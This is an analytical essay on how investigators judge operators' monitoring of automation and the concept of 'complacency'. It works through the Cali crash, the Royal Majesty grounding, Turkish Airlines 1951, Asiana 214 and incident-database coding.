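1. Lay out the sequence of events in the language of the job, with as little psychology as possible. This takes timed records such as cockpit voices, radio calls, flight data and computer entries. Aeronautica Civil's analysis shows what can go wrong without it. It has the pilots recognising their deviation and turning right more than a minute after a remark timed at 21:40:40, which would be after the crash. The recorded turn began at about 21:39:21.
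2. Divide the sequence into episodes where needed, and explain the choice of starting point. The evidence is in the timeline itself, at points where behaviour or the state of the system changes abruptly. Aeronautica Civil began its series of errors with the crew's acceptance of runway 19. Had it begun a minute earlier, with a misunderstood clearance and a computer that deleted Tulua, the opening event would have looked less like a bad decision by the crew.
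3. Find out how the world looked and changed during each episode. Investigators need the recorded values and also knowledge of how the equipment presented them. At Cali the missing display settings left a hole here.
4. Identify people's goals, where their attention was and what knowledge they were using. Clues come from what is normal at that stage of the work, what colleagues were doing, how the organisation treated earlier cases, and how people learned what they knew. American's training records showed only pass or fail, and the voice recording covered only the last half hour, so the investigators could not tell whether the pilots had briefed the approach before that.
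5. Only then describe the events in psychological terms, linking each term back to specific evidence. This step needs no new data, just a trail that others can check. "Loss of situation awareness" is Dekker's example of a label that investigators tend to reach in one leap.

Dekker accepts that any reconstruction of what the pilots saw is an approximation, open to revision when new evidence turns up. The evidence from Cali has too many gaps for a full reconstruction. Investigators had much more evidence after the crashes of Turkish Airlines 1951 and Asiana 214, whose crews did not notice that their airspeed was falling.

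### Objections

Dekker grants that counterfactuals help people find countermeasures. The NTSB calculated that if the pilots had retracted the speedbrakes one second after starting to climb, the aircraft could have passed 150 feet above the point where it struck. As a criticism of the pilots, this calculation does little to explain why they left the speedbrakes extended when they had been given few cues, but it is valuable to designers. The NTSB used it to ask the FAA to study speedbrakes that retract automatically at full power. Boeing's engineers warned that automatic retraction might make the nose pitch up and down, so even a sound counterfactual does not settle what to build. According to *Boeing 757-223*, an FAA page on the lessons of the crash, the accident also prompted the requirement for terrain awareness and warning systems in transport aircraft.

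I think Dekker goes too far, though, when he writes that stressing what people did not do "explains nothing about what actually happened".

 

Any claim that the R mix-up contributed to the crash is itself a counterfactual, because it implies that the aircraft would not have turned east without the mix-up. Such claims help explain why the aircraft hit the mountain, but not what the pilots were thinking.

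A harder objection is that local rationality can excuse anyone. Dekker writes that what people do must make sense to them, "otherwise they would not do it", and that is as true of a drunk driver as of a careful pilot. It is also true of the others involved in the Cali crash, whose choices were reasonable from their own positions. The Colombian government had given both beacons the letter R. Jeppesen, which supplied the charts and the database, gave R only to Romeo because an industry standard forbade duplicate identifiers and Bogotá is the larger city.

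Investigators can also grant this kind of understanding selectively. Aeronautica Civil explained at length why the controller, who found two of the captain's questions nonsensical, could not be expected to realise that the flight was in trouble. He had no radar, limited English and no training in probing a crew's difficulties. This is a fair reading, and on that basis Aeronautica Civil concluded that he neither caused nor contributed to the accident. The controller worked under Aeronautica Civil's own rules. The same analysis explains the pilots' confusion almost as sympathetically, but the report attributed all four probable causes to them.

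The best reply is that local rationality is a method of explaining actions, not of assigning blame. Its explanations must also rest on evidence other than the action itself, not on assuming whatever beliefs would make the action reasonable. There is such evidence for the claim that the pilots took R to mean Rozo, because the chart showed R beside Rozo and the captain had just asked to fly direct to Rozo.

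Some conduct is careless by any standard, and a method that never identifies it is incomplete. The New Zealand authority suggests a substitution test. If another pilot with the same skill and experience could have made the same error, the authority treats it as a problem of the system. But that standard is very easy to meet, so a bad habit that every pilot shares would pass.

The rule about verifying entries is the strongest ground for criticising the Cali crew. It existed before the flight and was meant to catch any wrong entry, so a pilot did not need to know about Romeo to see its purpose. Skipping the check would have been a lapse even if the flight had landed safely. How serious a lapse it was depends on how often American's crews skipped the same check on flights that did land safely, which the investigators did not report.

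## The grounding of the Royal Majesty in 1995

On June 10, 1995, six months before the Cali crash, the cruise ship Royal Majesty was carrying 1,509 people from Bermuda to Boston when it ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. Its officers believed they were 17 miles further east, in the deep-water lanes that lead to Boston. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue cost about $7 million. As with Cali, the main question is how much checking a careful crew would have done.

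The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) attributed the accident partly to the officers' "overreliance" on automation. Raja Parasuraman, a psychologist who studied how people monitor machines, has cited the case with his colleagues as an example of complacency. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that the word was used too freely. In their view, an operator is complacent only if he checked the automation less often than a defensible standard required, and missing a failure does not show that he did.

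### How the ship left its track

The ship's autopilot followed a programmed route and corrected for wind and current, using positions from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes after the ship left port on June 9, the cable to the GPS antenna pulled away from its connector. The signal came back briefly, then disappeared for good at about 13:11. Without a satellite signal, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from the last known position, heading and speed, and does not account for wind or current. An east-northeasterly wind pushed the ship sideways for the rest of the voyage, while the displays showed it on its track. The error grew to 17 miles in about 33½ hours, roughly half a mile per hour.

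The receiver signaled the change by giving a one-second series of chirps, showing SOL and DR on its screen, and marking its data as invalid in the stream it sent to the autopilot. Raytheon, which made the receiver, assumed that the autopilot would read that mark. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had not programmed it to do so because its designers expected a failed GPS to send blank fields or a position that stopped changing.

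A safeguard in the autopilot also failed at that moment. The autopilot compared the GPS position with its own dead-reckoned position and sounded a loud alarm if they differed by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver was also dead reckoning, both positions came from the same compass and speed log, so they agreed and the alarm stayed silent.

### What the officers could see and hear

The table lists the cues in order, and the last column shows how someone who believed the GPS was working would probably have interpreted each one. The interpretations of the Loran-C and the two buoys come from the officers' testimony. The others are reconstructions of the kind used in Dekker's five steps.

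| When | Cue | Likely reading if the GPS was working |
|---|---|---|
| June 9, 12:52 and 13:11 | One-second chirps from the receiver in the chart room, behind the main console | A brief loss of signal, if anyone heard them |
| From 13:11 until the grounding | SOL and DR in small letters on the receiver's screen | The same, if anyone noticed them |
| Whole voyage | Position from a second receiver, the land-based radio system Loran-C, also in the chart room | A backup to consult if the GPS failed |
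| June 10, 18:45 to 19:20 | A radar target where the BA buoy, at the entrance to the lanes, should have been | The BA buoy, on time |
| About 20:30 | A yellow light to port, which a lookout reported | Perhaps a lane buoy, since those had yellow lights |
| Soon afterwards | High red lights to port, which both lookouts reported | Hard to explain |
| 20:42 to 20:46 | Fishing boats calling a "cruise boat" by radio and giving a position | A call to some other ship |
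| By 21:45 | No sign of the next buoy, BB, by eye or on radar | The radar had missed it |
| A few minutes after 22:10 | Blue and white water dead ahead, which a lookout reported | Hard to explain |

For more than a day, the only evidence of trouble was in the chart room. The officers went there every hour, about 30 times in all, to plot the ship's position, and they copied the coordinates from the same screen that showed SOL and DR. All of them knew what the letters meant, but they testified that they never saw them.

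The letters were much smaller than the normal status information. They had appeared on earlier voyages during what the crew called "chopping", when the signal dropped out for a few minutes. The NTSB suggests the officers may have learned to pay them little attention. Somebody noticed the letters immediately after the grounding, which shows they were legible, but by then the officers were looking for a fault in the GPS.

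The radar target at 18:45 was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the BA buoy, that happened to appear at the time, bearing and distance the chief officer expected. This coincidence must have strengthened everyone's trust in the display just before the contrary cues began. The chief officer could not confirm the buoy by eye because of glare from the setting sun, and he thought the GPS made confirmation unnecessary. He told neither the master nor the second officer, who relieved him at 20:00, that he had not seen it.

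The NTSB found it reasonable that the second officer did not answer the fishing boats' radio calls, because the position they gave was about 17 miles from where he thought he was and they conveyed no urgency. Here the investigators judged him by what he believed at the time. But he held the same belief minutes earlier when he heard about the red lights, and they wrote that he "should have been concerned" then. The difference is defensible, since lights seen from his own bridge were harder to dismiss as irrelevant to his ship. The lights were on radio towers on Nantucket, about 30 miles from the traffic lanes and normally not visible from there.

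The investigators then went further than their evidence allows, writing that the second officer would have detected Nantucket if he had switched his radar from the 6-mile to the 12-mile range. At 20:45 the ship had about 23 miles to run to the shoal, which is 10 miles from the island, so Nantucket was at least 13 miles away. On the ship's course, the island would have come within 12 miles only about 15 minutes before the grounding. The depth sounder would have given a better warning. Someone had left its alarm at the harbour setting of 0 metres, and the NTSB estimated that the usual 3-metre setting might have alerted the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

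The second officer's response to the missing BB buoy is the strongest evidence against him. The master's posted instructions told officers to call him if they failed to sight a navigation mark by the expected time. When the master asked about the buoy at 21:45 and again at about 22:00, the second officer said he had seen it, although he had not. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy. He had sighted the buoys both by eye and by radar on earlier trips, so he had reason to find its absence odd. His false report would have been a serious fault even if the ship had docked in Boston on time. It also suggests that he trusted the display completely, because he had little reason to lie about a buoy if he thought the ship might be heading for a shoal.

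His testimony is incomplete. The grounding happened in international waters, so the NTSB could only take part in a Coast Guard inquiry and had no power of its own to question witnesses or demand records. Nobody at the inquiry asked him whether he had been listening to the radio channel, and the company later released him.

### The probable cause

The NTSB gave four probable causes. Two concern the officers: their overreliance on the automated bridge system and the second officer's failure to act on several cues. Another is Majesty Cruise Line's failure to train its officers adequately in the automation and its implications for teamwork on the bridge. The other is deficiencies in the design and implementation of the system and in the procedures for using it. The contributing factors the NTSB named were weak international standards for training and for the design, installation and testing of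 such systems.

Ample evidence supported the findings about the company and the equipment. The second officer had joined the ship on May 1 and was standing watch alone three weeks later, after on-the-job training with no simulator, checklist or exam. The receiver had a switch for a loud external alarm, but the installer never connected it. The autopilot could use either GPS or Loran-C but could not compare them. The company's written rules required officers to check the position at least every 30 minutes but did not say how. The master's hourly plots were GPS coordinates copied onto paper, so they agreed with the GPS map.

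This statement of cause is broader than the one for San Antonio, which left out the monitoring system's timer, or the one for Cali, which attributed the accident entirely to the pilots. The investigators concluded that the ship probably would not have grounded if the automation had been properly implemented and integrated with the people using it.

They also wrote that STN Atlas "should have" programmed its autopilot to recognise the invalid-data mark. This has some support independent of the grounding, because the company claimed compatibility with the data standard that contained the mark. The company had also warned in its manual that a navigator overseeing a faultless system might lose interest.

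### How much checking is enough

*Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes Moray and Inagaki's objection that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator when the fault may be "poor systems design". Their test needs a standard of adequate checking. That standard cannot be constant attention, because perfect vigilance is impossible for human beings, as Sharpe and Tyndall (2025) argue in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*. An officer also has other work, and verifying a working receiver takes time away from watching for ships.

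A simple model balances the two. Suppose that each comparison of the GPS with the Loran-C costs $c$, that the GPS fails silently $\lambda$ times per hour on average, and that every hour of steering by a false position carries an expected loss of $h$. If an officer compares the receivers every $T$ hours, the checks cost $c/T$ per hour. A failure occurs on average halfway between two checks and goes unnoticed for $T/2$ hours, which costs $\lambda hT/2$ per hour. The total is smallest when

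$$T=\sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda h}}$$

The failure rate is based on the NTSB's statement that the GPS had proved reliable over 3½ years, or about 30,000 hours. The ship had entered service only three years before the grounding, but the difference hardly matters here. The other inputs are made up. A check costs $1, for about a minute of an officer's time. In the open ocean, a false position costs $100 an hour, mostly in wasted fuel. Near the shoals, it carries a 3% chance per hour of a $7 million grounding, for an expected cost of $210,000 an hour.

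| Silent failures | Open ocean: check every | Near the shoals: check every |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 14 hours | 19 minutes |
| 1 in 30,000 hours | 24 hours | 32 minutes |
| 1 in 3 million hours | 10 days | 5 hours |

On the middle row's schedule, an officer should compare the receivers about once a day at sea and every half hour near Nantucket. By noon on June 10, the two positions would have been nearly 12 miles apart, although the officers expected them to agree within a mile. One proper comparison would have exposed the failure, and a crew that made none fell short of even this relaxed schedule.

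The bottom row describes an officer who trusts the position-fix alarm. If he believes that it catches 99 of every 100 silent failures, he has to guard against only one missed failure in 3 million hours. He could then cross the ocean without making a single comparison, and near the shoals he could go longer than a four-hour watch between comparisons. The NTSB found that the crew relied on the alarm in much this way. It called this a primary/backup inversion, a term from Wiener and Curry (1980) for when people stop reading the instrument and wait for the backup warning instead. The NTSB thought the officers probably did not know that the alarm could not detect dead reckoning, but still called their sole reliance on it inappropriate.

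So the answer depends largely on whether that trust in the alarm was reasonable. The officers' experience gave it some support, since chopping usually did set the alarm off, but this told them only about failures that made the GPS position jump around. A clean record of 3½ years also cannot establish a rate as low as one failure in 3 million hours. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, it rules out only rates above about one failure a year, the top row of the table. The record may not have been clean, because a silent failure on a voyage that ended safely could have passed unnoticed.

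The result also depends on the assumed cost of a check. The officers were already in the chart room every hour, near both receivers, so comparing the receivers would have taken a few more seconds. If a comparison cost 10 cents instead of $1, even the officer who trusted the alarm should have made one about every 1.7 hours near the shoals. In the open ocean he could still have gone 77 hours without one, longer than the whole voyage. The case that the crew checked too little is therefore fairly strong for the last two watches, when the ship was approaching land, and much weaker for the first day. Assuming a higher cost for the grounding would strengthen the case, and $7 million is arguably too low for a ship with 1,509 people on board.

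It is also uncertain how often the officers compared the receivers. The navigator and the chief officer said they did so from time to time. The chief officer testified that at 17:00 and 18:00 on June 10 the Loran-C showed a position about 1 mile southeast of the GPS position. At the drift rate above, the ship was by then about 14 miles west of the GPS position. The Loran-C gave the correct position at the grounding, and the NTSB found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier. The NTSB concluded that nobody was making deliberate comparisons, but it did not explain the chief officer's testimony.

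The test fits the SOL and DR letters poorly, because the officers looked at that screen every hour, a respectable rate compared with most of the table, and still missed what it showed. Looking more often might have made no difference. Moray and Inagaki's point about design seems right here, because larger letters or a continuous alarm would have helped more than extra glances.

Gemma Innes-Jones, a consultant whose 2012 paper Aerossurance also quotes, would drop the word "complacency" and ask how much risk a person perceived and how much they were willing to accept. By that distinction, the chief officer mainly misperceived the risk, because he thought the GPS had already identified the buoy. A company could correct that belief by teaching officers what the alarm cannot detect, but telling them to be more careful would not change it.

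### The reply to the critics

In 2008, Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens defended concepts of this kind against Dekker, Woods and Erik Hollnagel, who had argued that situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation were folk models without scientific standing. The dispute involves complacency because of its link to trust. Parasuraman and his colleagues pointed to a large body of experiments and argued that researchers can measure these things through behaviour, physiology and people's own ratings, aided by computational models. They also held that the concepts are distinct from performance and that claims about them can be proved wrong.

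If an experimenter can record how often someone looks at an instrument before anything fails, attention is measured separately from performance, and too little looking can explain a missed failure without circularity. This is a good answer to the objection that complacency is just another name for missing the failure.

It only partly meets Moray and Inagaki's demand, though. An eye tracker could show that an officer looked at the Loran-C twice in a watch, but not whether twice was enough. Judging that requires a standard, either from a calculation like the one above or from what competent officers do on voyages that end safely. The NTSB had neither kind of standard for the Royal Majesty. It also had no recording of where anyone looked, only the officers' testimony, and part of the chief officer's account is inconsistent with the ship's position.

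## Turkish Airlines 1951 and Asiana 214, two crews who missed a falling airspeed

Nobody had told the Royal Majesty's officers how often to compare their receivers. Airline pilots have a clearer standard, which requires somebody in the cockpit to watch the flight instruments at all times. The NTSB applied it to Eastern Airlines flight 401, a Lockheed L-1011 that descended into the Florida Everglades on December 29, 1972, while its crew dealt with a faulty indication of the nose gear's position. According to the FAA's *Lockheed Model L-1011*, the autopilot had disconnected without their noticing. The NTSB (1973) gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to monitor the instruments during the last four minutes of the flight. It also found that they had not heard an altitude alert, and that the captain had not made sure one pilot was always watching. A careful crew would very probably have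 caught the descent in four minutes. The pilots of Turkish Airlines 1951 and Asiana 214 had well under a minute to notice their falling airspeed.

### Turkish Airlines 1951

On the morning of February 25, 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul crashed in a field 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots in the cockpit. The first officer was flying, on his 17th training flight with passengers, and the captain was instructing him. A safety pilot sat behind them to point out anything they missed. The official account is the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010). The Board also commissioned a separate study of the crew, *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (Dekker, 2009).

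The trouble began with one of the 737's two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground by timing a radio echo. The left one read −8 feet while the aircraft was still at 8,000 feet, and the Board never found out why. Because the altimeter did not flag the reading as an error, the autothrottle, which adjusts engine thrust to hold a chosen speed, kept using it.

The pilots knew something was wrong. A landing-gear warning horn had sounded when the aircraft was nowhere near landing, and the captain had said "radio altimeter". But they were flying on the right-hand autopilot, which took its height from the right altimeter, and Dekker argues that everything in their manuals and training implied that this protected them. The autothrottle actually used the left altimeter whichever autopilot was on, and no pilot manual or training course explained this.

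Just before a normal automatic landing, the autothrottle cuts the engines to idle. It does so when, among other conditions, the radio height is below 27 feet, the flaps are well out, and the aircraft is no longer holding a set altitude. The radio height was falsely reading −8 feet, and the pilots met the last condition as soon as they began descending from 2,000 feet.

Engines dropping to idle are fairly easy to notice on a steady approach, but this flight had to descend steeply while slowing down, which takes idle thrust anyway. The controller had turned the flight onto the runway's centre line only 5.5 nautical miles out. At 2,000 feet, the flight needed at least 6.2 miles to meet the glide path, the ideal line of descent, from below, so the pilots had to catch the glide path from above.

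| Local time | What happened | Speed in knots |
|---|---|---|
| 10:24:13 | The crew start down from 2,000 feet. A second later the autothrottle goes to idle and its display changes to RETARD | 168 |
| 10:24:36 | The safety pilot mentions a radio altimeter failure, and the captain acknowledges it | 158 to 169 |
| 10:24:46 | The aircraft meets the glide path at about 1,300 feet | 169 |
| 10:25:04 | The captain calls 1,000 feet. Soon afterwards the crew set landing flaps and a target speed of 144 knots | 160 |
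| 10:25:17 | The captain starts the landing checklist | Just above 144 |
| 10:25:23 | The speed drops below the target at about 750 feet | 144 |
| About 10:25:38 | The frame around the speed reading turns amber and flashes | 126 |
| 10:25:47 | The stick shaker, which vibrates the controls to warn of a stall, starts at 460 feet | 107 |
| 10:25:56 | The pilots set full thrust, but the aircraft has already stalled | |
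| 10:26:02 | The flight recorder stops | |

For about the first 70 seconds, the engines were doing what the pilots wanted. The word RETARD on the display also seemed normal, because it appears during an ordinary idle descent, and the autothrottle had entered that mode five minutes earlier when the first officer asked for such a descent. But after the crew's latest selection, the display should have read MCP SPD. Dekker thinks a pilot on his 17th flight in the type was unlikely to have that knowledge ready. This is plausible, but it doesn't apply to the captain, who had nearly 11,000 hours on the 737. He was probably busy matching the descent to the glide path at that moment.

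### Dekker and the Dutch Safety Board

Dekker took much the same approach he had proposed after Cali and classed the Turkish Airlines crash as an automation surprise. In his account, the crew had to notice that the speed had not stopped falling and that the autothrottle had not changed mode. People notice a change far more readily than the absence of one, especially when things have begun as expected.

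The Board accepted this for roughly the first 75 seconds. It wrote that it was not clear why the crew missed the loss of speed after that, but in its conclusion the Board still attributed the stall to "a failure of monitoring the airspeed and pitch attitude" and to a faulty recovery.

Dekker's argument about absent changes is weaker after the speed fell below 144 knots, a mark the pilots had set themselves. Fifteen seconds later the frame began to flash. Dekker concedes that a pointer above or below its mark has "immediately visible meaning", though he argues that a moving tape of numbers shows falling speed less clearly than an old round dial. One of his own comparisons counts against that claim. In 1984 a DC-10 with round dials crossed the runway threshold at New York's Kennedy airport 50 knots too fast, after its autothrottle failed to slow it. The autothrottle had been unreliable for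 a month and had failed to reduce speed earlier in the same journey.

The landing checklist explains more. It overlapped almost exactly with the 24 seconds in which the speed was too low, and the pilots had to look at switches and lights all over the cockpit to complete it. The safety pilot was also passing on a message from the cabin crew and then telling them to sit down. Dekker photographed how a captain might hold the airline's large checklist card and found that it could hide his speed display, although he admits that nobody will know how this captain held it. Some evidence suggests that the card wasn't in the way. The Board noted that the speed was about 125 knots when the captain called out 500 feet, so he spoke at about the time the frame began to flash. If he read the height from his main display, he was looking at the same screen that showed the speed on its other side.

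The Board and Dekker also differed on whether the pilots should have abandoned the approach. Turkish Airlines required them to do so if the approach was not stable at 1,000 feet in cloud. The Board gave four reasons it was unstable: the flaps were not at the landing setting, the engines were idling, the checklist was unfinished and the speed was too high. Dekker treated the checklist as the only lapse the crew could have known about, but he overlooked the flaps, which the crew did not set for landing until 900 feet. The speed was about 160 knots, trivially above the limit of 159.

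This criticism, like that of the Cali pilots for not verifying their entry, depends little on hindsight. Here, though, there is some evidence of how common the lapse was. The Board and Dekker both cite research showing that crews often land from approaches that are not fully stable, so the breach is weak evidence that this crew was unusually careless.

Dekker and the Board give different accounts of the recovery. Dekker says the pilots set full power at 10:25:51, as they disconnected the autothrottle, and that it was too late for this crew to recover. The Board puts full thrust at 10:25:56. When the stick shaker started, the first officer pushed the thrust levers forward, but the captain took over and the autothrottle pulled the levers back to idle. The Board held that an immediate and correct response would have kept the aircraft flying, so the nine seconds between the stick shaker and full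 thrust are a serious part of its case against the crew. Dekker's timeline largely removes that delay.

Dekker dated his study July 2, 2009. The Dutch Safety Board (2010) presented its findings on May 6, 2010, and did not include the study in its appendices. A copy was circulating by February 2011, when xetroV, Machinbird and Piltdown Man (2011), three users of the pilots' forum PPRuNe, discussed it. The study drew wider attention in January 2020, after two crashes of the 737 MAX, a later version of the aircraft. Duvar English's *Boeing's responsibility 'buried' in safety report on fatal 2009 Turkish Airlines crash* relays a New York Times report that unpublished expert findings had blamed "risky design choices" at Boeing and contradicted the Board's report. The study is now on the Board's website, probably because of the Times report.

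The Board criticised Boeing more openly than "buried" suggests. It wrote that Boeing, not Turkish Airlines, had the prime responsibility for solving the altimeter problem and could have realised how the fault might affect safety. The published report does not include Dekker's blunter argument that Boeing's advice after the crash, which in effect told crews to mistrust the machine and "stare harder at it", left a single fault able to cause the same accident again.

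### Asiana 214

On July 6, 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 from Seoul struck the seawall in front of a runway at San Francisco, killing three of the 307 people on board. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) describes a sequence that began with the pilots rather than a sensor. They accepted a controller's instruction to hold 180 knots until 5 nautical miles from the runway, then mismanaged the descent and ended up well above the glide path.

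The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was new to the 777. To descend faster, he selected an autopilot mode that aims for the altitude set on the control panel. The aircraft was below that altitude, so it began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode in which it no longer controls speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change.

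The Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilots failed to monitor airspeed and altitude, NTSB says* (2014) says the pilots "inadvertently shut off" the automatic throttle. This is slightly misleading, because the autothrottle was still engaged but wasn't doing anything, so a pilot who glanced at the switch would have found it on.

At 500 feet the aircraft had just slowed to the correct 137 knots and was only slightly above the glide path. But the engines were still at idle, the speed was still falling, and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute, when about 700 would have kept it on the path. About 15 seconds later, at about 200 feet, the crew realized they were low and slow, but they did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer do so.

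The NTSB listed four parts of the probable cause: the mismanaged descent, the unintended deactivation of automatic speed control, inadequate monitoring of airspeed, and the late decision to go around. It attributed the poor monitoring to expectancy, increased workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. The evidence for these four factors differs.

- Workload is visible in the recorded flight path, since the crew were correcting a high approach until the last half minute. The radio signal that normally guides pilots down the glide path was also out of service.
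- Fatigue has support from the clock. The crash happened at about 11:28 in the morning, which was 3:28 at night in Seoul. This makes tiredness likely but doesn't show that it delayed anyone's glance at the speed.
- Expectancy and reliance on automation are close to being one explanation. The pilot flying told investigators that he had expected the autothrottle to keep the aircraft from getting too slow.

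The Asiana pilot's statement is direct evidence of what he believed, which the Turkish crew could not give. But he made it after the crash, when he had a reason to describe his error as a misunderstanding rather than a lapse in attention, and knowing the outcome can change what people remember thinking. His actions fit his statement, because a pilot who knew that nothing was controlling his speed is unlikely to have left the thrust levers at idle for so long.

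Christopher Hart, the NTSB's acting chairman, said that the crew "over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted", as quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014). At least for the speed, the over-reliance resulted from the misunderstanding. Pilots ordinarily rely on an autothrottle to hold the speed, and this pilot mistakenly thought it was still doing so.

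### How the two findings compare

There is better evidence of what a competent crew would have noticed for Turkish Airlines 1951, because other crews had faced the same fault. It had occurred on the same aircraft on each of the two days before the crash. The Dutch Safety Board later learned of four similar incidents, and in those that followed the crash, the crews also landed safely after disconnecting automatic systems. This seems to suggest that competent pilots catch the problem.

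But all of those aircraft were on the glide path and in a stable approach, where idle thrust would have looked wrong at once, and some of the later crews had probably heard about the accident. These cases show that pilots usually notice the fault when nothing hides it, but not how many would have noticed it at Schiphol. A closer match may be a 737 approaching Bournemouth in the dark in 2007. Dekker cites it as another case of pilots struggling to detect a subtle autothrottle failure.

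Dekker's other evidence is about the mode display rather than the airspeed. In one study he cites, pilots had still not seen 32% of the mode changes they had made themselves about 20 seconds later. In another, which he co-wrote, eye trackers on 12 flights showed that crews never looked at about 40% of the changes. These figures make it easy to believe that good pilots would miss the word RETARD, but they don't show how often good pilots would fail to look at the airspeed for 24 seconds, which is what the Board faulted.

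The pilots at San Francisco had more to notice. The approach was visual, they had been struggling with it for miles, and lights beside the runway showed that they were sinking below the glide path. The Flight Safety Foundation nonetheless called the indications at 500 feet deceptive. In both accidents the pilots wanted the speed to fall and missed when it should have stopped falling.

Nobody has gaze data for either flight, but the finding that the Turkish pilots did not notice the falling speed is sound. No one mentioned it on the voice recording until the stick shaker started, and then the safety pilot called "Speed" within three seconds. The recording also shows what the pilots were doing instead, but not that doing it was unreasonable. The Board's grounds for that judgment were the safety rules, some general research and the fact that the aircraft had stalled, so "failure of monitoring"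 depends on the crash more than "did not notice" does.

The Asiana finding has more evidence behind it than the Turkish Airlines one. The four pilots survived and could explain their actions, and they were slow to react even after they knew they were too low and too slow. Investigators can criticise that delay without guessing how noticeable the falling speed was. The NTSB's finding about the late go-around is therefore firmer than its finding about monitoring, although some delay is normal when people suddenly realise that an approach has gone wrong.

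The two agencies also treated factors beyond the crew differently. The Dutch conclusion begins with the altimeter and describes a "convergence of circumstances" that includes air traffic control, Boeing, the airline's safety programme and gaps in training. None of the Dutch report's 11 recommendations is addressed to pilots. The NTSB's four-part cause is entirely about the crew. The NTSB lists the complexity of Boeing's automatic systems and poor descriptions of them in manuals and training as the leading contributing factor. Yet of the 27 recommendations the NTSB (2014) issued, 15 went to the FAA, 2 to Boeing and 4 to Asiana, and the rest concerned firefighting and the airport.

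The Board's criticism of Boeing could also reflect hindsight bias, since Boeing receives about 400,000 technical reports a year and very few were about this fault. But the Board cited evidence from before the crash. In 2004 Boeing's safety review board discussed two cases in which the autothrottle went into landing mode at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. That year Boeing also added a warning to a guide for use before departure, saying that crews should not use the associated autopilot or autothrottle for landing if a radio altimeter was out of order. This is reasonable evidence, independent of what happened at Schiphol, that Boeing understood the mechanism.

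### Airspeed as a basic duty

Some pilots thought the Dutch investigators had been far too kind to the crew. James Albright, in *case study turkish airlines 1951*, complains that they mentioned the pilots "as if they were bystanders to the crash". He has a good case. An aircraft that gets too slow near the ground may not recover, and checking the speed takes about a second, whatever has gone wrong. The Turkish pilots could not have known how the left altimeter affected the autothrottle, but they did not need to know that to see that their speed was 130 knots when it should have been 144. Dekker's evidence about their training explains why they did not predict the fault, but it explains much less about why nobody saw the low speed.

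The Turkish Airlines crew also knew when to check their speed. They had selected 144 knots and could expect the speed to reach it within seconds and the engines to speed up to hold it. Any of the three pilots, checking every 10 seconds, would have seen the speed at most about 12 knots low, with some 14 seconds left before the stick shaker. If each had a 20% chance (a made-up figure) of going 24 seconds without a useful look at the speed, and their lapses were independent, all three would miss the drop less than 1% of the time.

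The pilots' lapses were not independent, however, because the same checklist and cabin message occupied all of them. If one task takes everyone's eyes off the speed at once, a third pilot adds little protection. Dekker cites research for the UK's aviation regulator that found people were poor at detecting failures in constantly reliable automation, even after a catastrophic failure, and that training made no significant difference. A rule requiring pilots to monitor more closely may therefore prevent few accidents, even if it is fair.

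Pilots' duty to monitor airspeed is compatible with giving them a better warning. The Board faulted the crew, and it also asked Boeing and the regulators to assess an audible low-speed warning. A pilot looking at a flap lever would hear such a warning but would not notice a flashing frame.

As on the Royal Majesty, it is harder to say how much checking is enough, since the Turkish crew's procedures also required them to read the checklist. Eye trackers like those used on Dekker's 12 flights could measure how long competent crews normally go between glances at the speed during that checklist. If the gaps rarely exceed 10 seconds, the Turkish pilots fell well short of their colleagues. If gaps of 20 or 30 seconds are common, the pilots were doing what others do on flights that land safely. The same measurement would test Boeing's 2004 decision that the fault was not a safety problem, which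 it based partly on the belief that pilots would get enough warning to step in.

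## How incident databases and HFACS code complacency

Years after an accident, safety analysts more often work from a database of coded reports than from the report itself. Complacency has been one of the codes for decades. An analyst who counts it sees that a coder chose the label, but not the checklist or cabin message that occupied the pilots, so the count is no more reliable than the coder's grounds for choosing it.

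### The ASRS definition and Wiener's question

The most widely repeated definition of complacency comes from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which has collected voluntary, confidential reports since April 15, 1976, from pilots, air traffic controllers and others who have seen or caused something unsafe. Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, counted 1,464 reports in the first three months, 62% of them from pilots and other aircrew. Staff removed names before filing the reports, and the FAA waived some penalties for people who reported.

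The ASRS definition of complacency, quoted in a research review in MITRE's *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2021), is self-satisfaction that can lead to a lack of vigilance, "based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Later papers credit the definition to Billings and colleagues, but it does not appear in their first report. Prinzel's NASA memorandum *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (2002) still used almost the same wording 26 years later.

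The definition combines a feeling, a behaviour, a belief and a judgment that the belief was unjustified. A coder can at best observe the behaviour. One of the first reports to ASRS shows how hard the judgment is. On May 16, 1976, the computer that processed radar data at Miami's air traffic control centre failed for five minutes. The "display frozen" warning also failed, so the controllers' screens looked normal. Any controller who kept trusting the screen was making a false assumption about the state of the system, but had no reason to doubt it. If two aircraft had collided in those five minutes, a coder could easily have judged that assumption unjustified. No aircraft collided, and the FAA responded by changing the software to give controllers better fault messages.

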